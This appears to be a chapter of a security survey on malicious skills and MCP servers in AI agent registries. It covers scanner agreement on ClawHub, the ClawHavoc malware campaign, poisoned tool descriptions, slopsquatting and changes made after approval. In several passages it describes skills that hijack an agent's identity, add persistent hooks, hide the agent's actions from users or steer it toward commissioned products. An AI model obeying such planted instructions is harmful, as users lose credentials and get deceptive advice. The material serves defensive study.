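The official MCP Registry mostly verifies names. A publisher must log in to a GitHub account to publish under its name, and must prove control of a web domain to use the domain's name. If a listing points to a package on npm or PyPI, the package must include the listing's name. These checks make it hard to impersonate a known company, but an attacker can still publish malware under a verified name. The registry stores only each server's description and location, and leaves scanning to the package repositories and to the directories that reuse its data.

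ClawHub, by contrast, examines content closely but largely leaves disputes over names to a claims process, in which staff review evidence that a name belongs to someone else.

### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

Operators use several scanners, hoping one will catch what another misses. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues tested how much ClawHub's scanners overlap. Two of the six researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and four for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, one of the scanners tested. They recorded ClawScan's final verdict and the findings of VirusTotal, the static rules and SkillSpector for the latest public version of nearly every skill on ClawHub on 31 May 2026.

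ClawScan had judged 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. The researchers do not offer the 0.3% figure as an estimate of how common malicious skills are. The "suspicious" label is broad and covers skills with unclear disclosure or more authority than they seem to need.

They counted a scanner as flagging a skill if it returned "suspicious" or "malicious". The shares below are the percentages of each group that each scanner flagged:

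| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static rules | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |
| All | 67,453 | 7.7% | 6.6% | 48.7% | 47.2% |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8%. Of these, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. Koc and colleagues had expected substantial overlap, and they conclude that a registry relying on a single scanner would miss everything that scanner misses.

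The 81.9% figure mostly reflects how many more skills SkillSpector flags than the other two scanners. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, while VirusTotal and the static rules together flagged fewer than 10,000. Even if SkillSpector had also flagged every one of those, at least 71% of flagged skills would have had only one flag.

### Measuring one overlap

VirusTotal and the static rules make a fairer comparison because they flag similar numbers of skills. Their results divide the registry as follows:

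| | Static rules flag | Static rules do not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal flags | 586 | 4,639 | 5,225 |
| VirusTotal does not flag | 3,848 | 58,380 | 62,228 |
| Total | 4,434 | 63,019 | 67,453 |

Together, the two scanners flagged 586 + 4,639 + 3,848 = 9,073 skills, and both flagged 586 of them, or 6.5%. This percentage is called the Jaccard index. It is 100% if two scanners flag exactly the same skills and zero if they flag none in common.

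VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of all skills, so if its results were unrelated to those of the static rules, it would have flagged about 343 of the 4,434 skills that the static rules flagged. It flagged 586, or 1.7 times as many. The two scanners therefore tend to flag the same skills, but only weakly, and part of this tendency may arise because skills with bundled code contain more for both to flag.

Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for chance, but it also counts the skills that both scanners left alone. If *o* is the share of skills on which two scanners agree and *e* is the share expected by chance, then

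κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. VirusTotal and the static rules agree on 586 + 58,380 skills, so *o* is 87.4%. Because each scanner leaves more than nine in ten skills unflagged, two unrelated scanners with the same flagging rates would agree on 86.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.874 − 0.867) / (1 − 0.867), or about 0.05.

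All three pairs have a low kappa, but the highest value each pair could have reached differs greatly. If one scanner flags half the registry and another a twentieth, they cannot agree closely even when every flag from the second is also on the first one's list. The chance figures and maximums here follow from the published counts:

| Pair | Shared flags | Expected by chance | Jaccard index | Highest possible | Kappa | Highest possible |
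|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static rules | 586 | 343 | 6.5% | 85% | 0.054 | 0.91 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 9.4% | 16% | 0.045 | 0.16 |
| Static rules and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 10.4% | 13% | 0.082 | 0.14 |

SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static rules flagged, which is a good deal of agreement despite a kappa of 0.082. VirusTotal and the static rules diverge more.

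The scanners can disagree without either being wrong, because they look for different problems, whereas kappa was designed for raters who answer the same question. VirusTotal looks for known malware in files. The static rules most often flagged dangerous command execution, access to stored credentials and secrets left in the text, all of which can occur in a skill whose author meant no harm. Even two perfect scanners with these separate tasks could have a kappa near zero. The figure supports running both if a registry cares about both kinds of problem, but it does not measure how well either one works.

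OpenClaw's own example for ClawScan shows two scanners disagreeing about a skill that the security company Trail of Bits deliberately made malicious. The skill claims to summarise CSV files but also prints the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords. In the example output, Cisco's skill-scanner misses this behaviour and reports the skill as safe with no findings, while SkillSpector rates it a medium risk for the same behaviour and recommends caution.

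### The 192 missing results

Koc and colleagues argue that VirusTotal and SkillSpector detect different kinds of problem. In their view, malware sits in bundled code, where VirusTotal finds it, while SkillSpector detects excessive authority and poor disclosure. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206.

However, the paper also states that the other 192 malicious skills have no SkillSpector result. If SkillSpector never finished examining them, then it flagged all 14 malicious skills for which it produced a result, and the 6.8% measures how often it finished examining malicious skills, not how well it detects them. Those 14 skills had an average risk score of 82 out of 100, compared with 59 for suspicious skills.

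About 1,230 skills in the dataset lack SkillSpector output. If the 192 malicious skills are among them, results are missing for 93% of the malicious skills and about 1.5% of the rest. A gap that large is unlikely to be random. ClawHub may have blocked these skills before it started using SkillSpector, or stopped processing them after another check identified them as malicious, but the paper does not give a cause. "No result" could also mean a completed scan with no findings, since the published totals fit either meaning. The dataset records each scanner's status for every skill, so other researchers can check. OpenClaw's announcement reports the figure of 14 out of 206 without mentioning the missing results.

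The same gap affects the claim that 50 malicious skills had no flag from any scanner. The paper attributes the malicious verdicts to the skills' origin, metadata and moderation history. But if SkillSpector did not examine most of the 50, those skills got past two scanners rather than three.

Scanners also show little sign of confirming each other on the malicious skills. Only 22 of the 206 had flags from both VirusTotal and the static rules. Koc and colleagues describe 74.8% of the malicious skills as the region where scanners corroborate one another, but that figure counts skills flagged by either.

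### Verdicts from a model

The 206 are also a flawed test of any scanner, because GPT-5.5 gave 99.6% of the verdicts in the dataset and received the scanners' output before deciding. A VirusTotal detection may have led it to call a skill malicious, so VirusTotal's 72.8% may partly measure VirusTotal's influence on GPT-5.5. SkillSpector's 75.3% of suspicious skills has the same weakness, and since SkillSpector also uses a language model, it and GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and call the verdicts a "silver standard", meaning useful automatic labels that no person has confirmed.

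The model's verdicts often differed from the scanners' results. It classified as clean 35% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, 31% of those the static rules flagged and 41% of those SkillSpector flagged. It also classified as suspicious 5,333 skills that no scanner had flagged. For most listings, the verdict users see therefore depends heavily on the model's classification, and the study has no independent measure of how often that classification is right.

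Some cases make the overruling look reasonable. One skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files using the login session of an app on the computer. SkillSpector gave it the maximum score of 100, but the skill discloses what it does, and ClawScan rated it clean. A skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was rated suspicious because it also accepts commands through channels that its description does not adequately disclose.

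ClawScan's "malicious" verdict covers more than skills built to harm the person who installs them. It gave that verdict to a browser automation skill that openly promotes getting past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. The likely victims are the websites the skill visits, and antivirus software has no particular reason to flag it. ClawHub can reasonably refuse to distribute such a skill, but it would be a mistake to count it as malware that a scanner missed.

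SkillSpector reported possible data exfiltration in 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues instead compare the raw counts, 1,196 clean skills and 996 suspicious ones, and infer that handling sensitive data is not what makes a skill suspicious. The clean count is higher only because there are many more clean skills. The inference is still partly right, because dangerous code execution differs far more between the groups, appearing in 0.7% of clean skills and 5.2% of suspicious ones.

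Human labels would resolve much of this uncertainty. The collection already includes skills that people had verified as malicious, but the researchers withheld those labels from the first release. They suggest that a later version could add human judgements, concentrating on skills where the scanners disagree or only one flagged the skill. Such a sample would show which scanner is usually correct when they disagree. Estimating recall would also require people to review a random sample of the 26,470 skills that no scanner flagged and the model classified as clean.

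## Malicious uploads: the documented campaigns

Most evidence about real attacks on tool pools comes from case reports, in which a security company describes malicious listings it has found and traces what they do. A case report can establish that an attack took place and how the attacker meant to reach victims. It can't show how common such attacks are, because it covers only what someone noticed. The listings described here were harmful when first published, unlike those that became harmful through a later update.

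### ClawHavoc

The largest documented campaign hit ClawHub in late January 2026, while OpenClaw was rapidly gaining users. Anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish there. *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. Four days later, seven attackers released 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu.

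The campaign got its name from *ClawHavoc* (2026), which the security company Koi published on 1 February. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. The audit found 341 malicious skills, and Koi attributed 335 of them to a single campaign. More than a hundred posed as cryptocurrency tools and 57 as YouTube utilities. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it.

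On Macs, the skills led to Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, private files and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Windows users got a trojan that could record their keystrokes.

Of the other six skills, two offered what looked like a working search of a prediction market but opened a backdoor whenever someone ran one. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, which can hold the keys to paid AI services, to an outside address. The remaining three told users to install a fake login tool. Koi lists these three separately from ClawHavoc, although their Mac payload came from the same server as the main campaign's, so which skills belong to the campaign is partly a matter of judgement.

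### Why the counts differ

Other investigators soon published their own totals. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) concentrated on the hightower6eu account. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, assessed skills against a standard list of security risks for applications built on language models. The results are far apart:

| Who counted | What they covered | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 |
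| VirusTotal, 2 February | One account's skills, as far as analysed | 314 |
| Antiy CERT, 5 February | ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184 |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | 824 |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 skills on ClawHub | 49 "likely" |

The registry nearly quadrupled in size between Koi's two counts, which explains some of the difference between them but not the difference between Koi's figures and Antiy's. By 5 February, Antiy's two busiest accounts had together published 1,067 malicious packages, more than Koi counted in the whole registry eleven days later. The most likely reason is that Antiy included skills that moderators had already removed. It may also have counted several versions of one skill separately.

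Copying inflates every count of malicious uploads. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads* describes malicious skills that attackers cloned dozens of times under slightly different names, which fits the many duplicates that Wang and colleagues found in ClawHub's archive. Each copy gives users another chance to come across the lure, so the number of listings is a fair measure of exposure, but it overstates how many different attacks a scanner has to recognise.

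The *ClawdPwned* figure is about a seventh of Koi's for a registry of similar size. Its researchers may have collected their skills after moderators removed many of the malicious ones, or may have required stronger evidence. Koi published the names of its 341 skills, but Guo and colleagues point out that Antiy released counts and descriptions without the samples, which makes the lists hard to reconcile.

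### The fake prerequisite

The usual ClawHavoc skill had professional-looking documentation that listed a helper program, which was the malware, as a prerequisite. The documentation gave Windows users a download link and Mac users a command to paste into the terminal. Antiy found documents of 500 to 700 lines, probably written by a language model, in which users could easily mistake this step for routine setup.

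In the trick that security researchers call ClickFix, the attacker persuades people to run a harmful command themselves, usually by presenting it as the fix for a problem. Antiy CERT argues that the trick was well suited to OpenClaw's early users, many of them programmers, because they were used to installing extra components to get AI tools working.

The malware was kept outside the listing. VirusTotal found that one of the skills, which claimed to provide Yahoo Finance data, contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine flagged it, but several engines flagged the program it told Windows users to download. VirusTotal's model-based reader also flagged the skill because it instructed users to download and run unknown software. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes a follow-up wave in which the lure moved to a polished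 website posing as the home of an official OpenClaw tool.

The reports disagree about who was supposed to carry out the setup step. Koi, VirusTotal and Antiy mostly describe a person following instructions, while Guo and colleagues and Unit 42 describe an agent doing so. This matters for defence because a person who has to open a terminal and paste a command may become suspicious, whereas an agent with command-line access could finish the installation as part of its task unless its software requires permission first.

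There is little evidence about victims. Antiy found 60 skills from a third account still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total. That figure doesn't show how many machines the attackers got into, because a person or agent still had to install the helper after downloading a skill, and some of the downloads may have been automated.

### An anatomy of 703 malicious skills

Guo and colleagues built a larger collection for MalSkillBench, with 703 malicious skills from 50 accounts. They took the names of skills and accounts from public disclosures, searched ClawHub and its mirrors for those skills and for others by the same accounts, and recovered deleted ones from version histories. Two researchers read each skill before including it.

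Most of the malicious skills are variations on one attack. A fake prerequisite appears in 607 of them (86.3%). Two accounts published 569 (81%). Of the malicious skills, 609 deliver malware, 33 steal credentials and 18 send out other data. About a third target cryptocurrency wallets or their owners.

The way the skills were collected probably exaggerates this uniformity. The collection started from disclosures, which favours attacks that somebody had already recognised. It then added everything else published by the known accounts, which favours accounts that publish in bulk. The other 48 accounts published only 134 skills, and as many as 96 of those may have used something other than a fake prerequisite. The attack methods could therefore look much more varied if counted by attacker instead of by skill.

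Twelve skills, or 1.7%, targeted the agent's goals or instructions instead of the computer. Guo and colleagues found nothing comparable in malicious packages. One skill added a hook to a coding agent's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Two others gave the agent a new identity, and a script rewrote its prompt to make it serve the skill author's project, collect other agents' prompts and recruit those agents. Another restricted the agent to a fixed reply and forbade it to explain what it was doing while it ran the skill's commands.

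VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) reported similar skills on 5 February, including some that changed what an agent would do the next time it started. Such attacks may be rare, but they are also harder to notice than a trojan, because a skill that only changes an agent's priorities doesn't have to download anything or contain anything that matches known malware. A collection that begins with public disclosures would contain few of these skills whether they are rare or just hard to notice.

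### Five skills that ClawHub had not blocked

ClawHub was already scanning new uploads when Unit 42 looked for malicious skills that had not been blocked. Unit 42 found five between February and May 2026, each with a different aim.

Two skills posed as macOS assistants for users of TradingView, a charting service for traders, and led to a data-stealing program. Like the February campaign, they lured people with a fake prerequisite, but they used a new server and different malware. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and returned no verdict on the other.

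A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer from the same server as the original campaign, which was still running more than three months after the first reports. Researchers at the software security company JFrog had disclosed this skill in March, but in mid-May VirusTotal still rated it clean and users could still download it. Unit 42 attributes the failure to scanners that do not process all of a skill's content.

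The last two made money through the agent's behaviour. One presented itself as a financial adviser for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and had the agent recommend products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet before a new token launched. The operator could buy the token at the lowest price and later sell it to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

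OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not state how many skills it examined, so its findings do not give a failure rate. They do show that a lure could still pass ClawHub's checks months after several companies had described it in detail. The two financial schemes, by contrast, contain no malware for a scanner to recognise. To object to the adviser, a reviewer has to decide that users who ask for financial advice are entitled to advice that is not influenced by the publisher's commission.

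### What ESET counted as malicious

The antivirus company ESET (2026) gave much larger numbers in a July threat report. Between March and May, the number of distinct skills its systems had scanned grew from 60,000 to almost 900,000. The number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000. This fivefold rise in blocked skills is weak evidence of more attacks, because ESET was examining fifteen times as many skills and the share it blocked fell from 1% to roughly a third of 1%.

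ESET also uses "malicious" more broadly than Koi does. One group of blocked skills teaches agents to attack company networks with tools such as Mimikatz, which both criminals and authorised testers use. The person who installs such a skill may be the attacker rather than the victim. Another blocked skill used Google's Gemini to evaluate videos and loaded the user's access key to do so. ESET said its concern was that the author could later change the instructions and steal the key, which makes the skill high-capability but not malicious. ESET doesn't break down the 3,000 by type, so nobody can tell how many resemble the ClawHavoc skills.

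ESET also had concerns about some of the skills it rated benign. Several offered to scan other skills for malware but did little more than look up hashes and addresses in online databases. An agent can then confidently report the resulting "not detected" to its user. In February, Koi had found fake security scanners among the ClawHavoc skills.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

An MCP server can carry an attack in the text that describes its tools. The model receives this text, like a skill's metadata, before any task begins. An attacker can add instructions to a tool's description, such as to prefer that tool over all others or to read a private file before using it. *MCP-ITP* (2026) calls the technique tool poisoning and credits Beurer-Kellner and Fischer with first revealing how serious it could be. The user may have no chance to object because the agent's interface may not display the text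 the model reads, as *MCP-38* (2026) notes in its catalogue of threats to MCP systems.

The poisoned tool's code can be harmless. All the damage may come from other tools the agent already has, such as one that reads files, and a scan of the server's code would then find nothing wrong.

Unlike the ClawHub reports, the following studies used tools that researchers built themselves. They show what an attacker could do and how much adaptation it would take, but they do not document an attack on real users. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) tested MCP clients with four poisoned tools of increasing sophistication, the first of which tried to make the agent read sensitive files. *MCP-ITP* presents an automated way to generate such attacks and reports that earlier prompt injections, written for tool results, succeed far less often when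 moved into a tool description.

### Package names that models invent

A language model that writes code sometimes names a package that does not exist. If an attacker registers the name on PyPI or npm, anyone who follows the model's suggestion installs the attacker's files. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* recounts an early experiment in which a researcher named Lanyado registered one such name on PyPI as a harmless, empty package. It received over 30,000 downloads within three months. Alibaba had pasted the mistaken install command into the instructions for one of its public repositories.

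Skills can spread these mistakes further. In January 2026 a security researcher registered the npm name react-codeshift, which a model had apparently blended from the names of two real packages. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reports that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to install it, and that downloads of the empty package began immediately. Aikido's *Slopsquatting AI package hallucination attacks* traces the name to one commit of 47 model-written skills, which other people then copied and adapted. Nobody had planted the name, and the people who copied the skills probably meant no harm. By the definitions used so far, those skills were vulnerable, and an attacker who had registered the name first could have exploited all of them at once.

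In the most recent measurement, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 the same programming prompts that Spracklen and colleagues had used on models from 2023 and 2024, and checked the package names in nearly 200,000 answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. The earlier study had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the commercial models had improved little, while the one open model in the new test had caught up with them. The models answered without looking anything up. An agent that checks the registry first would avoid many of these errors, but the check would not catch a name that an attacker had already registered.

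All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. The registries' rules prevent attackers from registering some of these names.

Churilov also found that 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had been registered about six months later. One of these packages had contained malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, which could belong to attackers, to researchers reserving the names or to developers who happened to choose them. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

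Churilov's list of names shared by all five models was publicly accessible by mistake for six months. This tested whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Outsiders registered the listed names no more often than the others, but the groups were small, so the comparison could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports a more alarming result for small models that people run on their own computers. The detector flagged package names 179 times, and in 90 of those cases the name already existed on PyPI, which Raj and Sahu interpret as squatting or low-quality imitation. Many of these may be false alarms, because at least 54 of the 90 involve names such as "pil" and "skimage", which programmers correctly use in code to load the packages Pillow and scikit-image. Churilov made a similar mistake in earlier versions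 of the other study, and correcting it removed 26 names from the shared list.

*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) studies malicious skills that steer a model towards a package of the attacker's choice. The skill itself contains no malware, because the harm comes through the code the model writes. Callahan reports for the news site Forkast that in July 2026 Spira and colleagues found that coding assistants may also invent a name when asked to fetch a repository or plugin, and often invent the same one each time. An attacker could then publish under that name, and the assistants would send users there.

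## Changes that arrive after approval

An agent may use a listing months after a scanner checked it, and by then the content may have changed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which someone alters a thing after a program checks it but before the program acts on the result. On a single computer the gap may last milliseconds, but in a tool pool it has no fixed end, because agents can load the listing at any time after the scan.

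An attacker can use this gap by submitting a harmless listing, which scanners correctly pass, and adding the harmful part once people have installed it. The change can come through a new version, outside content that the listing fetches, a new owner of the source repository, or a package that the listing depends on.

### A new version from the same publisher

An early case was postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Koi, the company that later named ClawHavoc, reported in September 2025 that the first fifteen versions had worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address.

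In Koi's account, an independent developer copied code from Postmark's public repository and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package, though summaries often describe the incident as a break-in at Postmark. The same developer published the harmless versions and the harmful one, so a check on the publisher's identity would have shown no change.

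Some scanners would also have had trouble detecting the added line. Email tools are expected to send email, and the copies went through the same service as the legitimate messages, so a rule that looks for unexpected network destinations would not have flagged them. The change is much easier to spot when a reviewer compares the new version with the previous one, because the reviewer has to explain one line instead of a whole program.

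Koi assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, and so estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. This is a guess at how many were exposed, and nobody has counted the victims.

In August 2026 the same approach turned up on skills.sh. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes the findings of Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents. Attackers copied existing skills and published the copies under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. After they had accumulated installations, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect login keys and passwords for cloud services, databases and other systems, and to send them out with details of the machine.

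One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity presented this as an aggregate, not a count of users, and could not say exactly how many people the attack had harmed. The total probably includes installs made while the skills were still harmless, and anyone who installed then and never updated would still have harmless files. But skills.sh ranks skills by installs, so those early installs may have helped attract later users.

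Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages and believes attackers were reserving their names for later use. An empty package contains nothing for a scanner to flag, and its first real content arrives as an update. Some of these names may belong to researchers or to companies protecting their brands.

### Content fetched from elsewhere

A skill that fetches a web page can become harmful if the page changes, even though the skill's own files, and therefore its hash, stay the same. A registry that rescans a skill only when its hash changes would not rescan it.

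The security company AIR demonstrated this in June 2026. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR published a skill of this kind on a popular marketplace and that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated it safe. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The skill was designed to be harmless and collected only users' email addresses.

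The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR, which sells protection against such attacks. *Partnering with Air*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes the founders as building "the software supply chain defenses for AI". AIR also advertised the skill, so the number is a poor guide to how far an unadvertised skill would spread.

The scanner results are more informative. "Safe" accurately described the files at the time, but the verdicts did not show that someone outside the listing could later decide what the skill did. A registry could flag every skill that takes instructions from an outside page, but this would include skills from many honest publishers, who send agents to online documentation because it stays current. Reliance on an outside page fits better in a rating of what a skill can do than in a verdict on malice.

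The tool descriptions of a remote MCP server can also change between sessions. The agent's software can record the descriptions a user approved and request approval again if they change, but it can't detect changes to the code behind the tools.

### A new owner at an old address

The GitHub address that an index stores for a skill includes the owner's account name. If the owner renames or abandons the account, someone else may be able to claim the old name and publish different files at the address the index still lists. GitHub prevents this only for repositories that had reached a certain level of use.

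Holzbauer and colleagues looked for skills exposed to such a takeover on skills.sh and on SkillsDirectory, another index. They found 121 skills in seven vulnerable repositories. Five of the repositories had 77 skills on skills.sh, and the other two had 44 on SkillsDirectory. The researchers tested the repositories without publishing anything, kept the account names reserved so nobody else could take them, and informed the platforms.

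Most of the exposed skills on skills.sh had few users, with a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032. The number of exposed skills is probably higher than reported, because the team had to register accounts by hand and tested only repositories with at least five GitHub stars. The untested repositories are less popular, so they may add many listings but fewer users.

Hosting the files avoids this problem, and the researchers recommended that the indexes distribute skills directly, as ClawHub does. SkillsDirectory already offered downloads from its own website, but its command-line tool still fetched skills from GitHub.

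### A changed dependency

A package that a skill loads may also change while the skill's own files stay the same. Two linked attacks in March 2026 show how this can happen.

The first incident involved Trivy, a widely used open-source vulnerability scanner. Many organisations use a component hosted on GitHub to run Trivy automatically whenever they build their software. According to *The Supply Chain Is the Attack Surface*, on 19 March a group called TeamPCP redirected 76 of that component's 77 version labels to files that stole credentials. Build systems that requested the component by one of those labels ran the malicious files, while Trivy's scans still appeared to succeed. Systems that requested an exact commit, meaning one saved state of the repository, were not affected by this change.

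Five days later, TeamPCP used a stolen PyPI publishing token. JFrog's *Supply chain attackers are coming for your agents* dates the compromise of LiteLLM to the same day. LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a common way to call different language models. A skill or MCP server that automatically installed the newest version could have picked up malicious code without any change to its own listing.

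In the Trivy attack, the component that delivered the malware was meant to run a scanner. This is a problem for anyone who relies on scanning, because each scanner a registry adds is more software it has to trust, along with that software's dependencies.

### Hashes and pins

The basic defence is to make sure that the files an agent installs are the ones somebody reviewed. If *R* is the reviewed content, *D* is the delivered content and *H* is a hash function, the installer accepts the delivery only when

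*H*(*D*) = *H*(*R*).

With a modern hash function, it is not practical to construct different files that match a given hash. A match is therefore very strong evidence that the files being installed are identical to the reviewed files, but it is no evidence that the reviewed files were safe. If the publisher's server supplies both the files and the reviewed files' hash, anyone who controls that server can change both, so the installer needs to get the hash from a source the publisher cannot alter, such as the reviewer's own records.

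Pinning applies this idea to installation. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, gives each commit a 40-character identifier computed from its files and history. A marketplace can list a plugin with the identifier of the commit its reviewers read. This is more secure than listing a version label, because the repository's owner can move a label to different files, as TeamPCP did.

A pin covers only what is in the commit. It would not have helped against a change to AIR's web page, and it doesn't lock the versions of outside packages. Package managers can record those versions in a lockfile, which lists the exact version and usually the hash of every package, including packages that other packages load. If a skill's instructions have the agent install the newest version of a package, pinning the skill doesn't control which version the agent installs.

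Users who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would not have had their emails copied. But most users eventually need an update, and somebody has to review it. Some teams wait a few days before accepting a new release, hoping others will find problems first. This helps only if somebody else is looking for problems, and it also delays urgent fixes.

### Plugin4Shell, a pin that the agent did not verify

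A pin protects the user only if the installing software enforces it. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in how the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI handled pinned plugins (*Plugin4Shell*). The agents requested the pinned commit but did not check that the files they received belonged to it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make an agent install different files while the plugin still appeared pinned. AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the attack requires no action from the victim.

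The repair is short. As Constantin explains in *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the agent has to identify what it actually fetched and stop if that does not match the pin. AIR had found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September:

| Coding agent | Fix | What the vendor's public pages showed |
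|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released in June | Release notes did not mention the fix |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified in August | Changelog listed the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google had moved consumer users to another product |

Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE, the public identifier that companies use to track known software flaws. A company that relies on release notes to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to hurry with Claude Code's. Meanwhile, GitHub's documentation described pinned installations as immune to the kind of repository change that the flaw let through.

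AIR says no marketplace can fix the flaw, so users must update their agents. This is true of a marketplace that sends agents to the publisher's repository. A marketplace that kept its own copy of each reviewed plugin would probably have prevented the attack even with a faulty agent, because the publisher would not have controlled the copy. The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline are the agents that had the flaw. An attacker would still have needed control of a repository from which those agents installed plugins.

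### Signatures and build provenance

A publisher can add a digital signature to show who approved the files, which a matching hash alone can't do. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and the installer checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. It identifies the publisher only if the user knows whose key it is, and it doesn't show that the content is safe.

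How much a signature helps depends on who makes the change. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 as easily as the earlier ones. A stranger who claims an abandoned account name does not have the former owner's key, so an installer that has stored the key would reject the stranger's files. An installer that accepts any valid signature would install them. If a thief steals a publishing token, a signature helps as long as the publisher keeps the signing key somewhere else and the thief cannot use the build system to sign.

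Build provenance is a record of how a package was made. Many packages go through a build step that turns source code into the files users install, and those files can contain things that aren't in the public source. The build service creates the record by signing a statement that names the source repository, the commit and the build process. A user who trusts the build service can then confirm that the package came from source code that others could inspect. The record doesn't show that the source is harmless or that anyone has inspected it.

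Valid provenance for postmark-mcp could have shown that the package did not come from Postmark's repository. Users could have concluded little from a missing record, since many legitimate packages have none. Provenance adds less for a typical skill, because the files users install are usually the source itself. The useful record for a skill identifies the repository and commit that the registry copied.

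SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* argues that the open-source community spent years developing signing, provenance records and mandatory two-factor login for publishers, but the agent ecosystem appeared with none of them. "None" is now too strong, since NVIDIA signs its skills, plugin marketplaces can pin plugins, and Docker maintains a reviewed catalogue of MCP servers. The older controls also have limits, because a developer who turns malicious can still meet every requirement about identity and origin. npm, for example, already supported provenance when postmark-mcp appeared there.

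### Scanning again

Hashes, signatures and provenance records do not show whether new content is harmful, so someone has to examine it. If an index scans its listings once a day and harmful changes arrive at random times, each change is available for an average of twelve hours before the next scan, and agents that update automatically may fetch it during that time. Regular rescans, such as ClawHub's daily ones, can also catch malware in files that have not changed.

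A registry that hosts files can remove the delay by scanning each version before release. The Hacker News' *WordPress Blocks Six Backdoored WP Connect Plugins Before Malicious Releases Go Live* (2026) gives an example from outside the agent pools. In November, WordPress, which distributes plugins for its widely used website software, stopped malicious releases of six plugins before users could receive them. The releases contained backdoors meant to let attackers run their own code. The case shows that a large pool can hold back updates, but not how many malicious updates get through.

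An index that doesn't host the files can get a similar result by pinning each listing to the last commit it reviewed, if the user's agent verifies the pin.

Even a correct new verdict may come too late for people who have already installed the tool. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but TechRadar notes that users still had to delete their installed copies by hand. An agent could instead check its installed skills against the registry's current verdicts whenever it starts, and disable any now marked malicious. That would protect users who never see the warning, but a false positive could disable working software on many machines at once. The check would also miss skills that people had copied from one repository to another, unless the agent could match the copies to the original listing.

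## How many listings are malicious: the registry-wide counts

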